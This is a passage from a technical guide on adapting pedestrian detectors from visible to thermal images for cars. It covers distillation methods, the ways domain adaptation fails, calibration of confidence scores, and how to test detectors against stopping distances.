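The amount of data and tuning may matter more. Marnissi and colleagues had nearly four times as many training images of each kind, and they chose their settings for visible and thermal images. Adversarial training is sensitive to these settings, and a baseline often gets less tuning than the method it is compared with.

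FLIR's thermal images do not seem inherently hard to align. In Akkaya and colleagues' experiment, gradient reversal raised the accuracy for people on FLIR crops from 86.52% to 96.24%, even though the visible images came from COCO and showed different scenes. But those crops were already centred on the object, so the difficulty may lie in finding people in the full image. Settling the question would require training one detector on both datasets, with and without alignment, and tuning it equally carefully each time.

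### Borrowing from large visible-light models

A carmaker can start from a large pretrained network instead of a detector trained on a few thousand street images. One such network, DINOv2, learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a pretrained one, the teacher. The teacher stays fixed, unlike in the mean teacher method.

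For AnyThermal, Maheshwari and colleagues used two copies of DINOv2, one fixed and one trainable. The fixed copy received a visible image and the trainable copy received a thermal image of the same scene. Each copy summarised its image as a list of numbers, and training made the summaries of matching images more similar and those of different scenes less similar. The method needs no labels, only pairs of visible and thermal images of the same scene. The two images can be slightly misaligned or taken at slightly different times, because the loss compares only whole-image summaries.

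To test the result, they froze the network and trained a small second network on labelled thermal images to assign every pixel to a class, such as car or person. The average overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 45.46% with the original DINOv2 to 53.47%. In distance estimation, the relative error fell only from 9.05% to 8.83%. They did not test detection, and matching whole-image summaries may do little for a distant pedestrian who fills a tiny part of the image.

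The variety of training images mattered more than their number. A version distilled only on aerial images did worse on city streets than the original DINOv2, and adding more city datasets soon helped little. Maheshwari and colleagues left out one large dataset because many of its visible images were too poor for the teacher to produce good features. Xie and colleagues gave dark pairs less weight for a similar reason. A carmaker that records pairs for distillation should therefore include plenty of well-lit scenes, even if the car will use the thermal camera mostly at night.

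Speed is also a concern. AnyThermal with its pixel classifier processed 6.8 images a second on a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, so a car moving at 40 mph would travel 2.6 m between images.

Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Det*, applied distillation to a complete detector, one that finds whatever object a user names in words. They translated more than a million captioned photographs into thermal-looking images and trained the detector on them. They then used unlabelled visible-thermal pairs, with a fixed visible-light detector as the teacher. The thermal detector learned to match the teacher's boxes, confidence scores and features. For the features, the loss was

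$$L_{\text{feat}}=-\ln\frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

where $c_0$ is the similarity between an object's thermal features and the teacher's features for the same object. The sum runs over that object and the others in the comparison, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. With $\tau=0.1$ and two other objects at similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05 if $c_0$ is 0.8 and 1.35 if it is 0.4. The thermal features of a pedestrian therefore have to resemble the visible features of that same pedestrian more than those of a nearby post. Adversarial alignment without pairs has no such check.

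On aligned FLIR images, the detector had an average precision of 0.372, compared with 0.359 for the best visible-light detector without thermal training, which is a small gain for so much extra training. On a newer version of FLIR, it scored 0.366 for people, while a detector trained with thermal labels scored 0.512. The ablation is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, because Grounding DINO, one of the visible-light detectors, scored 0.337 on aligned FLIR images in the main results and 0.200 in the ablation. Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute 0.021 of their improvement in the ablation to distillation.

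The unadapted detectors' scores may be more useful to a carmaker. At an IoU of 0.5, Grounding DINO, which had no thermal training, scored 0.636 in the main results (63.6 on the scale of the earlier FLIR table) and 43.5 in the ablation. Even the lower score is above the source-only 37.73, and the higher one is close to HT's 65.81, though the comparison is rough because the test images and classes may differ. Still, part of the gap that adaptation methods close may come from starting with a detector trained on only 2,064 visible images.

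### Which method to choose

The choice depends first on which thermal images the carmaker has.

| Method | Visible-thermal pairs | Labelled thermal images for training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-to-thermal translation (Guo and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Thermal-to-visible translation (Devaguptapu and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Diffusion translation (Eker and colleagues) | Yes, for the translator | Yes, from other datasets |
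| Mean teacher, SS-DC (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No |
| Distilled backbone, AnyThermal (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Yes, loosely aligned | Yes, for the layers added to it |
| Distilled detector, Thermal-Det (Ranasinghe and colleagues) | Yes | No |

A carmaker with unpaired images and no thermal labels for training should probably start with the largest visible-light detector that its car can run. It can train this detector further on greyscale versions of its own labelled images, some with inverted brightness, and then on the thermal images with a mean teacher. If the initial teacher detects too few people to produce useful pseudo-labels, adversarial alignment is worth adding before the mean-teacher stage.

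Translation makes more sense once there are some labelled thermal images, because real examples can correct the temperatures the translation model infers. It is also worth trying when the new thermal scenes differ greatly from the labelled ones, as on VTUAV. Distillation suits a company that has already recorded paired visible and thermal images. Recording them only for this purpose is harder to justify, since the measured gain in detection is still small.

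## How an adapted detector goes wrong, and how it shows

An engineer who adapts a detector without thermal labels gets little warning of failure, because the domain classifier's loss and the score on visible images can both look healthy while the detector misses people in thermal images. Most of the checks below therefore use a few hundred labelled thermal images, far fewer than training would need. (People can also deceive thermal detectors on purpose, for example with the specially patterned clothes in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), but the failures described here happen by accident.)

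### Thermal pedestrians land among visible background

A domain classifier learns to identify which camera a feature came from, regardless of what the feature shows. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed an example in which perfect alignment gives the worst possible result (*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, 2019). The numbers in their example can easily be applied to image patches.

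Suppose the backbone outputs a single number for each patch. The numbers for visible patches are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and patches above −0.5 show pedestrians. The numbers for thermal patches are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and patches below 1.5 show pedestrians. A detector that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as a pedestrian makes no mistakes on images from either camera.

Alignment now adds 1 to every visible number and subtracts 1 from every thermal one. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the visible pedestrians lie above 0.5 and the thermal ones below it. For any detector, the error rates on visible and thermal patches therefore add up to 100%, so a detector that is right about every visible patch is wrong about every thermal one. In the Ben-David bound, $C$ has risen from 0 to 1, while the two terms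 the engineer can measure are both zero.

Street images make this kind of mismatch more likely because they are mostly background. On a feature map of 2,400 cells, a distant pedestrian fills three or four. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work across domains, explains that background is abundant and easy to align, so it can dominate the alignment and pull the features of people towards the average background feature.

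The typical symptom is that the detector misses thermal pedestrians even when they are close and clearly warmer than the street, although its domain classifier does no better than chance at telling visible from thermal features. To check for this, an engineer can find the visible-light patches whose features are most similar to those of about 50 labelled thermal pedestrians. If most of those patches show posts or road, the adaptation has aligned pedestrians with background.

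A second check is how accurately the detector places its boxes. *Task-specific Inconsistency Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2022), which introduced the TIA method, sorts a detector's most confident predictions by their IoU with the nearest labelled object. A prediction counts as correct at 0.5 or more, misplaced between 0.3 and 0.5, and background below 0.3. In a comparison between foggy and clear street images, TIA was the first adapted detector to misplace fewer boxes than the unadapted one. Earlier methods, including Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, SWDA and HTCN, found more objects but did not reduce this error.

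The usual remedy is to align each class separately. *Deeply Aligned Adaptation for Cross-domain Object Detection* (2020) uses one domain classifier for proposals that contain objects and another for background. It sorts the source proposals using the labels, and it includes target proposals only if the detector scores them above 0.9 as an object or as background.

A simpler method, used in *Adapting Vehicle Detector to Target Domain by Adversarial Prediction Alignment* (2021), keeps one domain classifier but weights each prediction in inverse proportion to the number of predictions in its class. If 15 of 300 predictions are pedestrians and the other 285 are background, each pedestrian prediction gets 19 times the weight of a background prediction.

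TIA trains eight extra classifiers and four extra box predictors, and aligns how much they disagree about the proposals in each domain. Adding it to a detector with ordinary alignment raised mAP from 41.1 to 46.3 when adapting from photographs to clip art. Adding ordinary domain classifiers in the same places raised mAP to only 42.6, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gain. The closest evidence from thermal images is the FLIR comparison described earlier, in which EPM, which emphasises the centres of objects, scored 10 points higher than SWDA on people.

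All these methods depend on the detector's own predictions on thermal images. If the detector scores a warm post 0.95 as a person, class-wise alignment will pull the post's features towards those of pedestrians in visible-light images. Class-wise alignment, like instance-level alignment, should therefore start only after other training has made the detector's predictions usable.

### The two sets of images contain different shares of pedestrians

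Alignment can also fail because one street is busier than the other. Suppose 20% of the visible proposals and 5% of the thermal proposals contain pedestrians, and alignment has made the two distributions of features identical. The detector then labels the same share of proposals as pedestrians in both domains. Call that share $q$, and let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the shares of visible and thermal proposals it gets wrong:

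$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_S &\ge |0.20-q|\\
\varepsilon_T &\ge |q-0.05|\\
\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T &\ge 0.20-0.05=0.15
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines hold because a detector that labels too many or too few proposals as pedestrians must mislabel at least the excess or shortfall. The third holds because the distances from $q$ to 0.20 and from $q$ to 0.05 add up to at least 0.15, the distance between 0.20 and 0.05. So the two error rates sum to at least 15%, however good the detector is. If alignment is imperfect and the share of proposals the detector labels as pedestrians differs by up to $\delta$ between the domains, the minimum falls to $0.15-\delta$.

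Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(J(Y_S,Y_T)-J(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

Here $J$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $Y$ is the labels and $Z$ the features, and the result applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the features. For shares of 20% and 5%, the distance between the labels is about 0.20, so identical features give a minimum error of only 0.02. This is much weaker than the 0.15 from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. But the bound shows that the conflict remains when the features are only partly aligned. They also prove the bound for separate feature extractors, so giving each camera its own backbone does not help.

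The type of error depends on which street is busier. With 300 proposals per thermal image, 15 of them pedestrians, a detector that is perfect on visible images labels 60 as pedestrians, so at least 45 are wrong. (Non-maximum suppression would merge any that cover the same object.) If the shares are reversed, it labels only 15 proposals as pedestrians when 60 are, and misses at least 45. The signs of this failure are therefore many false alarms on empty roads or many misses on crowded ones.

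Differences of this size occur in real datasets. According to *Task-specific Inconsistency Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Cityscapes images contain 9.1 labelled objects on average and KITTI images 3.8. The paper attributes severe overfitting in the unadapted detector to this difference, and says it also makes the region proposal network's task harder. It adds that objects may also differ in size and position between domains, and that its own method leaves the whole problem unsolved.

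An engineer can check for this mismatch by counting pedestrians in the visible labels and in a few hundred labelled thermal images. The simplest fix is to choose visible training images with a similar number of people to the thermal ones. Another is to weight the visible proposals during alignment. If pedestrians make up 20% of visible proposals and 5% of thermal ones, visible pedestrians get a weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and visible background gets 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, so that pedestrians make up 5% of both sets. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) develops this approach, which matches features within each class and lets the class proportions differ.

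Without thermal labels, the engineer has to estimate the share of thermal proposals that contain pedestrians. If a detector flags 90% of pedestrian proposals and 10% of background proposals in visible images, and 14% of all proposals in thermal images, solving $0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.14$ gives a share of 5%. But if the detector finds only 50% of thermal pedestrians, the true share is 10%. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Li, Murias and colleagues, 2019) estimates the proportions by matching distributions while aligning the features, and reports good results even when the proportions differ greatly between domains. Li and colleagues were mainly interested in behavioural studies, so a builder of pedestrian detectors would still want to count the pedestrians in a labelled thermal sample.

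In the extreme case, the thermal recordings contain no pedestrians, perhaps because the carmaker drove on closed roads. *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2026) handles this by aligning only the background. It computes typical background features for each domain and keeps both sets in the same position relative to the typical features of labelled source objects.

### Alignment discards cues that only one camera records

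Some features help to find people in thermal images but have no counterpart in visible ones. For example, a feature that responds to a warm face above a cooler coat is active for many thermal pedestrians but almost never for visible images. A domain classifier could recognise thermal images from this feature alone, so gradient reversal suppresses it. The detection loss cannot counteract this because it is computed only on visible images, where the feature is useless.

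Johansson, Ranganath and Sontag (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, argue that requiring identical features is too strict when two domains overlap only partly. They give examples in which training on source data alone beats alignment. They also show that the features can keep everything needed to label source images but lose information needed to label target images. The engineer cannot see the resulting error without target labels.

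If alignment removes information the detector needs, the thermal score stops improving while everything else looks fine. The same symptom could equally mean that alignment has placed pedestrian features among background features. To tell the two apart, the engineer can freeze the backbone, train a small classifier on its features to separate pedestrians from background in labelled thermal crops, and test it on other thermal crops. The engineer can then repeat the test with the backbone from before alignment. If accuracy is, say, 92% with the earlier backbone and 85% with the aligned one, alignment has removed useful information. If accuracy holds up but the detector still fails, the features still contain the information and the later layers are using it incorrectly.

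One remedy is to add pseudo-labels, since training on them encourages the detector to keep thermal cues. Another is to keep the camera-specific information and let the detector learn how to use it. SS-DC does this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the camera-specific input separately from their other changes to how the detector combines features, so its contribution is unknown.

Methods that predict visible features from thermal images have a related difficulty, because one thermal image can match many visible ones. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by giving dark pairs less weight. They suggest that leaving out the night pairs worked less well because a network that has never seen a night pair may predict unreliable features from a night-time thermal image, and because some daytime images are also badly lit.

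### The visible images do not form one distribution

Without pairs, alignment can also go wrong because visible images vary more than thermal ones. Suppose 70% of a carmaker's visible images are from the day and 30% from the night, and their features form two separate clusters. The thermal features form only one, because people look much the same in thermal images day and night. To match the two sets, the backbone must either merge the visible clusters or split the thermal one 70 to 30. The domain classifier's loss does not depend on which thermal images go into which cluster, so a thermal image of a pedestrian at noon may end up in the cluster of visible night images. Adding more night drives to the training set would also change the target of the alignment, even though neither camera had changed.

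Zhang and colleagues designed a test for this problem using the larger FLIR dataset, whose visible images include day, night and glare scenes. They trained on 5,663 labelled visible images and 4,856 unlabelled thermal ones, and tested on 1,144 thermal images.

| Detector | People | mAP over five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 39.32 | 31.81 |
| Ordinary mean teacher | 51.40 | 41.25 |
| D3T | 52.75 | 43.04 |
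| SS-DC | 56.36 | 48.02 |
| Oracle | 77.05 | 64.19 |

SS-DC recovered 45% of the gap for people, compared with 99% on the original FLIR dataset. The mixed visible images may be part of the reason, but the test was also harder because Zhang and colleagues removed visible and thermal images that showed nearly the same scene. They also averaged precision over several IoU thresholds, which penalises badly placed boxes. 45% is probably the more realistic figure for a carmaker with unpaired images.

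The carmaker can check whether its own visible images are too mixed by training a new domain classifier on the frozen features to separate daytime images from night-time ones. If the classifier separates them easily, the carmaker should measure each group's distance from the thermal images and compare the adapted detector's misses by time of day.

The best-tested fix is SS-DC, which learns from the differences between visible conditions, though it is less certain that this explains its success. It beat D3T by 5.0 points on the mixed dataset, but also by 3.1 on the original one, which Zhang and colleagues describe as relatively uniform, so much of its advantage does not seem to depend on mixed lighting. Training the same detector once on daytime images and once on an equal number of mixed images would settle this. An easier option is to give dark visible images less weight, although the evidence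 for that comes from Xie and colleagues' paired training.

### Training is unstable and hard to tune without thermal labels

Adversarial training works only while the domain classifier and the backbone are roughly matched. *AIR-DA* (2023) argues that detectors often lose this balance because the domains differ so much in low-level features, such as texture, that the two networks train at different paces. Alignment then stays incomplete, and in a detector this can happen at several layers at once. To correct it, the paper adds image reconstruction to the adversarial training. Visible and thermal images differ more in these features than two sets of colour images do, so the imbalance is probably worse there.

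Training for longer can also undo the benefit of adaptation. Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to adapt a digit classifier between three datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. In all four of their tests, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined. Source accuracy kept improving, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline. They attribute the decline to the different proportions of each digit in the datasets.

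The choice of settings matters almost as much as the choice of method. SS-DC is not an adversarial method, but it has the same tuning problem. Zhang and colleagues tried ten combinations of two settings for the loss that separates shared from camera-specific frequencies. The mAP ranged from 44.27 to 48.02, which would mean recovering between 38% and 50% of the gap. Changing the number of filters from 100 to 10 lowered the score to 45.10. The only labelled thermal images they list are the 1,144 used for testing, so they presumably chose the best settings on the same images that produced the final score. A carmaker without thermal labels could not choose settings this way, and should expect a result somewhere within the range.

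Marnissi and colleagues report results for only one weight on their adversarial losses, so their detector may perform better or worse with a different camera for reasons unrelated to its design.

To check for instability, an engineer can repeat the training from different random starting weights, save the network at regular intervals, and score each version on a small set of labelled thermal images. If scores differ widely between runs, a single good result may be luck, and if they peak well before the end, training went on too long. The engineer can also use the labelled set to choose the settings, provided the final test uses different images.

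Context vectors are the best-supported way to stabilise adaptation between visible and thermal images, and they improved Marnissi and colleagues' detector considerably. A carmaker with no thermal labels could first run the adaptation on KAIST or FLIR, which have labels, and then reuse the settings and stopping point that worked best there. These may not be ideal for its own cameras, but they will be better than guessed values.

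### The teacher's errors become the student's labels

Pseudo-labels avoid the need to balance two networks against each other, but training on them can reinforce labelling errors. In the earlier example, the threshold left out a real pedestrian scored at 0.55 and kept a warm bin scored at 0.81. Training on those labels lowers the student's confidence in the pedestrian and raises it for the bin. The teacher's weights then move slowly toward the student's, which makes both errors more likely in the next round.

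The clearest measured failures are in Kennerley and colleagues' day-to-night comparison, where the three teacher-student methods scored up to 7.7 points below the unadapted detector. Zhang and colleagues warn that adapting between visible and thermal images is riskier, because the teacher's first labels are worse and the student's weights fluctuate more.

To detect this, the engineer has to compare the pseudo-labels with real labels at intervals and stop training when the pseudo-labels get worse. Counting them is not enough. Suppose a labelled sample of thermal images contains 400 pedestrians, and the teacher draws 200 boxes, of which 160 are right. Later in training it still draws 200, but only 120 are right. The share of pedestrians found has dropped from 40% to 30%, though the average confidence of the boxes may even have gone up.

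SS-DC pulls the student back towards the teacher at intervals. This restrains the student's fluctuations but also limits how much it can learn beyond what the teacher has learned, so the choice of interval matters. The measured gain was only about a point of mAP, even with further tuning.

*Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Balancing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning* (2023) instead estimates how uncertain the detector is about the class and box of each prediction. The method uses predictions with low uncertainty as pseudo-labels. It crops the image around uncertain predictions and uses those crops only for adversarial alignment. The pedestrian scored at 0.55 could then still contribute to training without a decision on whether it was a person. In thermal images, this depends on how good the uncertainty estimate is, since a warm bin can look convincingly like a person.

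### Confidence scores lose their meaning

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of its predictions at 0.8 confidence should be correct. A car that brakes when confidence exceeds a fixed threshold relies on good calibration. According to the 2023 paper on balancing self-training and adversarial learning, detectors are poorly calibrated after a change of domain, which also makes their pseudo-labels noisy.

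Calibration can fail even if alignment works perfectly within each class. Suppose again that 20% of visible proposals and 5% of thermal ones are pedestrians. A confidence $p$ learned from visible images then corresponds to a true probability $p'$ in thermal images:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80}$$

A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.46, so more than half of such detections would be false alarms. The car would need a confidence of 0.95 to have an 80% chance of being right. If thermal images contained more pedestrians than visible ones, the scores would be too low, and the car would fail to brake when it should. Pseudo-labels distort the scores further, because they train the student to give high confidence to whatever the teacher labelled.

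The usual scores do not show any of this. Average precision and log-average miss rate depend on the order of the predictions, not on their confidence values. If a detector squared every confidence, both scores would stay the same, but a pedestrian detected at 0.8 would drop to 0.64, and a car with a braking threshold of 0.7 would no longer brake for that pedestrian. The results on KAIST and FLIR therefore do not show how well calibrated the adapted detectors are.

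To check calibration, an engineer can group the detector's predictions on labelled thermal images by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. If 200 predictions have an average confidence of 0.85 and 120 (60%) are correct, the detector is overconfident by 25 percentage points in that range.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the detector's raw output by a single constant, chosen on labelled thermal images, before the logistic function turns the output into a confidence. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The order of the predictions does not change, so the correction cannot worsen the miss rate. However, one constant corrects only the average error. A detector that is overconfident about sun-warmed tree trunks by day and underconfident about people in heavy coats at night needs separate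 corrections, or a braking threshold set directly from false alarms and misses in each condition.

### A new camera, season or city undoes the fit

Adaptation fits the detector to the thermal images it trained on, including details the carmaker did not intend it to learn. A new lens changes how large pedestrians appear, and a new way of converting 16-bit readings changes their brightness. In summer, the road may be warmer than people's clothes. A new city changes how many people are in view, which brings back the problem of class proportions even if the camera stays the same.

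A detector trained on some sets of thermal images can do much worse on another. In Eker and colleagues' drone experiments, a vehicle detector trained on three labelled thermal datasets scored less than half as well on VTUAV as one that had also trained on labelled VTUAV images. Camera, height and location changed together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

Changes of camera are better studied in visible images. *Task-specific Inconsistency Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* reports results for detecting cars when adapting between the KITTI and Cityscapes datasets. With its method, TIA, average precision rose from 30.2 to 44.0 going from KITTI to Cityscapes, and from 53.5 to 75.9 in the other direction. These gains give a carmaker reason to repeat the adaptation when it changes its camera. However, the figures cover only cars, and a change of season affects thermal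 images in ways it does not affect visible ones.

Once the detector is in use, the first sign of trouble is likely to be a change in the number of detections per hour on familiar routes. An engineer can look for the cause without labels by training a domain classifier on the detector's frozen features to separate the old thermal images from the new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, the new images probably lie within the range the detector was adapted to. If it separates them easily, the difference may still be harmless, such as a different car bonnet at the bottom of the frame, so the engineer needs a labelled sample to check whether detection has got worse.

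If it has, the engineer can repeat the adaptation with the new images and keep the old ones in the training set, so that a detector adapted to winter still works in summer. Varying the thermal style during training, which helped Eker and colleagues on one of their two test datasets, may make repeats less frequent. After each repeat, the engineer has to correct the confidences and set the braking threshold again.

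## Testing an adapted detector before it is trusted on the road

A published miss rate is a poor basis for letting a car brake on a detector's output. It usually measures misses in single frames of fairly close pedestrians, and researchers may have chosen the detector's settings using the same images they scored it on. A carmaker needs to know how often the detector will fail to find a person in time to stop. The carmaker should first check the test images and the comparison, because a flaw in either would make every later measurement unreliable.

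### Keep the test drives apart from the training drives

A test measures how well a detector works on new streets only if none of those streets appear in its training data. That data includes the unlabelled thermal images, because adaptation fits the detector to them as well.

KAIST partly meets this condition. Hwang and colleagues divided its twelve sets of recordings into six for training and six for testing, without overlap, and balanced the two groups so that they contain similar numbers of pedestrians, day frames and night frames. Balancing is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes a difference that can spoil alignment on the road, where one street may be busier than another.

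The training images are a bigger concern. Marnissi and colleagues took their visible and thermal images from the same drives, so a carmaker whose visible images come from one city and thermal images from another should expect a worse result than their 44.60%.

*Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025) describes the aligned version of FLIR, which has 4,129 training pairs and 1,013 test pairs, as the de facto benchmark. In *D3T* (2024), Do, Kim and colleagues trained on 2,064 labelled visible images and 2,064 unlabelled thermal ones. The total is one fewer than the number of training pairs, so they probably took the visible images from one half of the pairs and the thermal images from the other. If so, the detector never trains on both images of a pair, but it may train on a visible image and a thermal image recorded a moment apart on the same street.

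The test images could also come from those drives, in which case the same parked cars, shop fronts and even pedestrians would appear in both training and testing. The number of images in each set doesn't show whether this happened. Unless a paper shows that no drive supplied both training and test images, it is safer to assume that some did.

The test that Zhang and colleagues built from FLIR-ADAS, the larger FLIR dataset, avoids part of the problem, because they removed visible and thermal images that nearly matched. These are its average precision scores for each class, with the share of the gap that SS-DC recovered:

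| Class | Source-only | D3T | SS-DC | Oracle | Share recovered by SS-DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.32 | 52.75 | 56.36 | 77.05 | 45% |
| Bicycles | 32.53 | 41.87 | 41.58 | 45.65 | 69% |
| Cars | 57.97 | 71.78 | 75.82 | 82.51 | 73% |
| Signs | 20.05 | 30.99 | 39.83 | 56.17 | 55% |
| Lights | 9.20 | 17.80 | 26.51 | 59.57 | 34% |
| All five (mAP) | 31.81 | 43.04 | 48.02 | 64.19 | 50% |

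SS-DC recovered much less of the gap for people than for cars or bicycles, so its average slightly overstates how well it detects pedestrians.

On the original FLIR dataset, SS-DC's share for people was 99%. The stricter metric on FLIR-ADAS can't explain the whole drop. It would have lowered both reference scores for people, but the source-only score rose from 28.51 to 39.32 and the oracle score from 74.80 to 77.05. The different images must therefore explain part of the change, but finding out how much would require scoring both datasets with both metrics.

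D3T's scores would give a share of 36% for people, but that figure is unreliable because D3T is a different type of detector from the source-only detector and the oracle.

### Give the unadapted detector a fair chance

Even when the adapted and source-only detectors share a design, a weak source-only detector makes adaptation look better than it is. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) found this problem throughout research on adapting detectors. Adaptation methods usually train on strongly altered images, with changed colours and blanked-out patches, and average the network's weights over time. Neither technique needs target images, yet researchers often left both out of the source-only detector and credited the whole improvement to adaptation.

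Kay and colleagues added both techniques to the reference detectors. This raised the source-only score by 7.2 points and the oracle's by 2.6 in the test from clear to artificially foggy streets. They also rebuilt five published adaptation methods with the same network and training settings. The improved source-only detector beat all five in the test from game images to real streets.

If SS-DC's reference detectors lacked these techniques and would gain as much from adding them, SS-DC's share for people on FLIR-ADAS would fall from 45% to 30%. The gains might be quite different on thermal images, so 30% only illustrates how much the share depends on the baseline.

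Kay and colleagues also separated the effects of adversarial alignment and self-training, which here means a mean teacher. These are the mAP scores on foggy streets, at an IoU of 0.5:

| Training | mAP |
|---|---|
| Source-only, with the added techniques | 59.1 |
| Adversarial alignment | 61.7 |
| Mean teacher | 63.7 |
| Both | 63.9 |

Alignment helped on its own but added almost no improvement when combined with the mean teacher. It also made training less stable, so Kay and colleagues left it out of their method. However, fog changes an image much less than switching from visible to thermal does, so alignment could still be useful where the first teacher finds few people in thermal images.

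Training settings can matter more than the choice of method. Stronger changes to the target images raised the mean teacher's score by 11.7 points, from 52.6 to 64.3, while the source-only detector and the best row of the table differ by only 4.8 points. If a group tunes these settings for its own method but uses the defaults for the others, the comparison mostly measures the effect of tuning.

A method's rank can also change from one dataset to another. Kay and colleagues saw this across foggy streets, game images and sonar images of fish. On thermal images, HT and D3T scored equally at detecting people in the original FLIR dataset, but HT led by 1.4 points on FLIR-ADAS. A carmaker should therefore compare at least two methods on its own images before choosing one.

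None of the audit's experiments covers visible-to-thermal adaptation. Better baselines could reduce the 42.5-point gain on KAIST, but they are unlikely to erase a gain that large. An engineer should train the source-only detector with the same network, pretraining, image changes and weight averaging as the adapted one, and repeat both training runs at least three times. The difference between the two detectors should be clearly larger than the variation between runs.

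### Choose the final version before opening the test set

Training a detector produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and their accuracy can differ greatly. In *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on game images and adapted it to real streets. They used Adaptive Teacher, a method that combines a mean teacher with adversarial alignment. The best checkpoint scored 47.44 for cars and the last one scored 28.35. Someone without labels for the real streets would have had no obvious reason to reject the last one.

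Researchers usually have labels for the target images and use them to choose the best model, sometimes taking those labels from the test set itself. According to Kay and colleagues, all published work on adapting detectors, including their own, chooses models with such labels. They therefore regard the published scores as upper bounds on what adaptation achieves.

When several versions of a detector are tested, the best score tends to overstate that version's true performance because it is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. That is roughly a third to half of the 3-to-5-point leads that separate many published methods.

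Yu and colleagues proposed a way to choose without target labels. It scores each checkpoint on two properties:

1. Stability. Change the network's weights slightly, run both versions on the unlabelled target images, and measure how much the boxes and class probabilities differ. Smaller differences are better.
2. Separation. Compute the average features of each class in the source and target images. The same class should have similar features in both, and different classes should be far apart.

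The method rescales both measurements across all the checkpoints and adds them to give each checkpoint a score. Over twelve combinations of adaptation method and dataset, the last checkpoints averaged 39.27, the ones selected by this score 42.52 and the best ones 43.39. Selecting by the score therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the last and best checkpoints. Selecting by the detector's own confidence gained only about one point.

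The method can still select a poor checkpoint. In one of the twelve cases, it picked one that scored 48.81 when another scored 55.53. Yu and colleagues did not test it on thermal images, where its use of the detector's own predictions to assign features to classes is a weakness. A detector that consistently labels warm posts as people might look both stable and well separated.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that adaptation is no longer unsupervised if it uses target labels to choose a model. This matters for a research claim, but a carmaker can afford to label a few hundred thermal images and can use them to choose its model. It should divide its thermal recordings into three sets, keeping all images from a drive in the same set: unlabelled images for adaptation, labelled images for choosing the checkpoint and settings, and labelled images for the final test. If the detector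 fails the final test and the engineers change it in response, they need images from new drives for the next test.

### Test at the distance where the car must start braking

The usual KAIST test leaves out small pedestrians. The standard subset that Hwang and colleagues defined starts at a height of 55 pixels, and Marnissi and colleagues used 50. KAIST's camera geometry shows how far away those people are. The aligned images are 512 pixels high and cover 39 degrees from top to bottom, so the focal length is

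$$F=\frac{512/2}{\tan(39^\circ/2)}\approx 723\ \text{pixels}$$

and a person of height $H$ at distance $D$ appears $723\,H/D$ pixels tall. An adult of 1.7 m is 50 pixels tall at 24.6 m. To stop from 40 mph on a dry road, the car needs 32 m.

| Height in the aligned image | Height on the thermal sensor | Distance of a 1.7 m adult | Distance of a 1.2 m child | Highest speed from which the car can stop for the adult |
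|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 pixels | 57 pixels | 11 m | 8 m | 21 mph |
| 55 pixels | 27 pixels | 22 m | 16 m | 32 mph |
| 50 pixels | 25 pixels | 25 m | 17 m | 34 mph |
| 45 pixels | 22 pixels | 27 m | 19 m | 37 mph |
| 38 pixels | 19 pixels | 32 m | 23 m | 40 mph |
| 26 pixels | 13 pixels | 47 m | 33 m | 50 mph |

The last column uses the earlier stopping-distance formula for a dry road. A good score for adults in the 50-pixel test therefore applies up to about 34 mph, or 30 mph on a wet road. For a child 1.2 m tall, the dry-road limit is about 28 mph.

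The second column matters because KAIST's thermal camera has only half as many rows as the aligned image. A person 38 pixels tall in that image covers only 19 rows of the sensor, and enlarging the image adds no detail. A newer camera with 512 rows and the same field of view would capture the same person with twice as many rows, so KAIST scores may underestimate how well it would perform at that distance.

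Hwang and colleagues' results show how quickly detection worsens with distance. They split pedestrians into three groups, with boundaries at 11 m and 28 m, roughly the stopping distances for 30 and 55 km/h. Their detector, which used both visible and thermal cameras, had a log-average miss rate of 50.09% for near pedestrians, 70.67% at medium range and 91.42% beyond 28 m. Adding the thermal camera lowered the miss rate by 17.6 points in the near group but by only 5.7 points in the far group, and they attribute the smaller gain to the thermal sensor's low resolution. The detector is old, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

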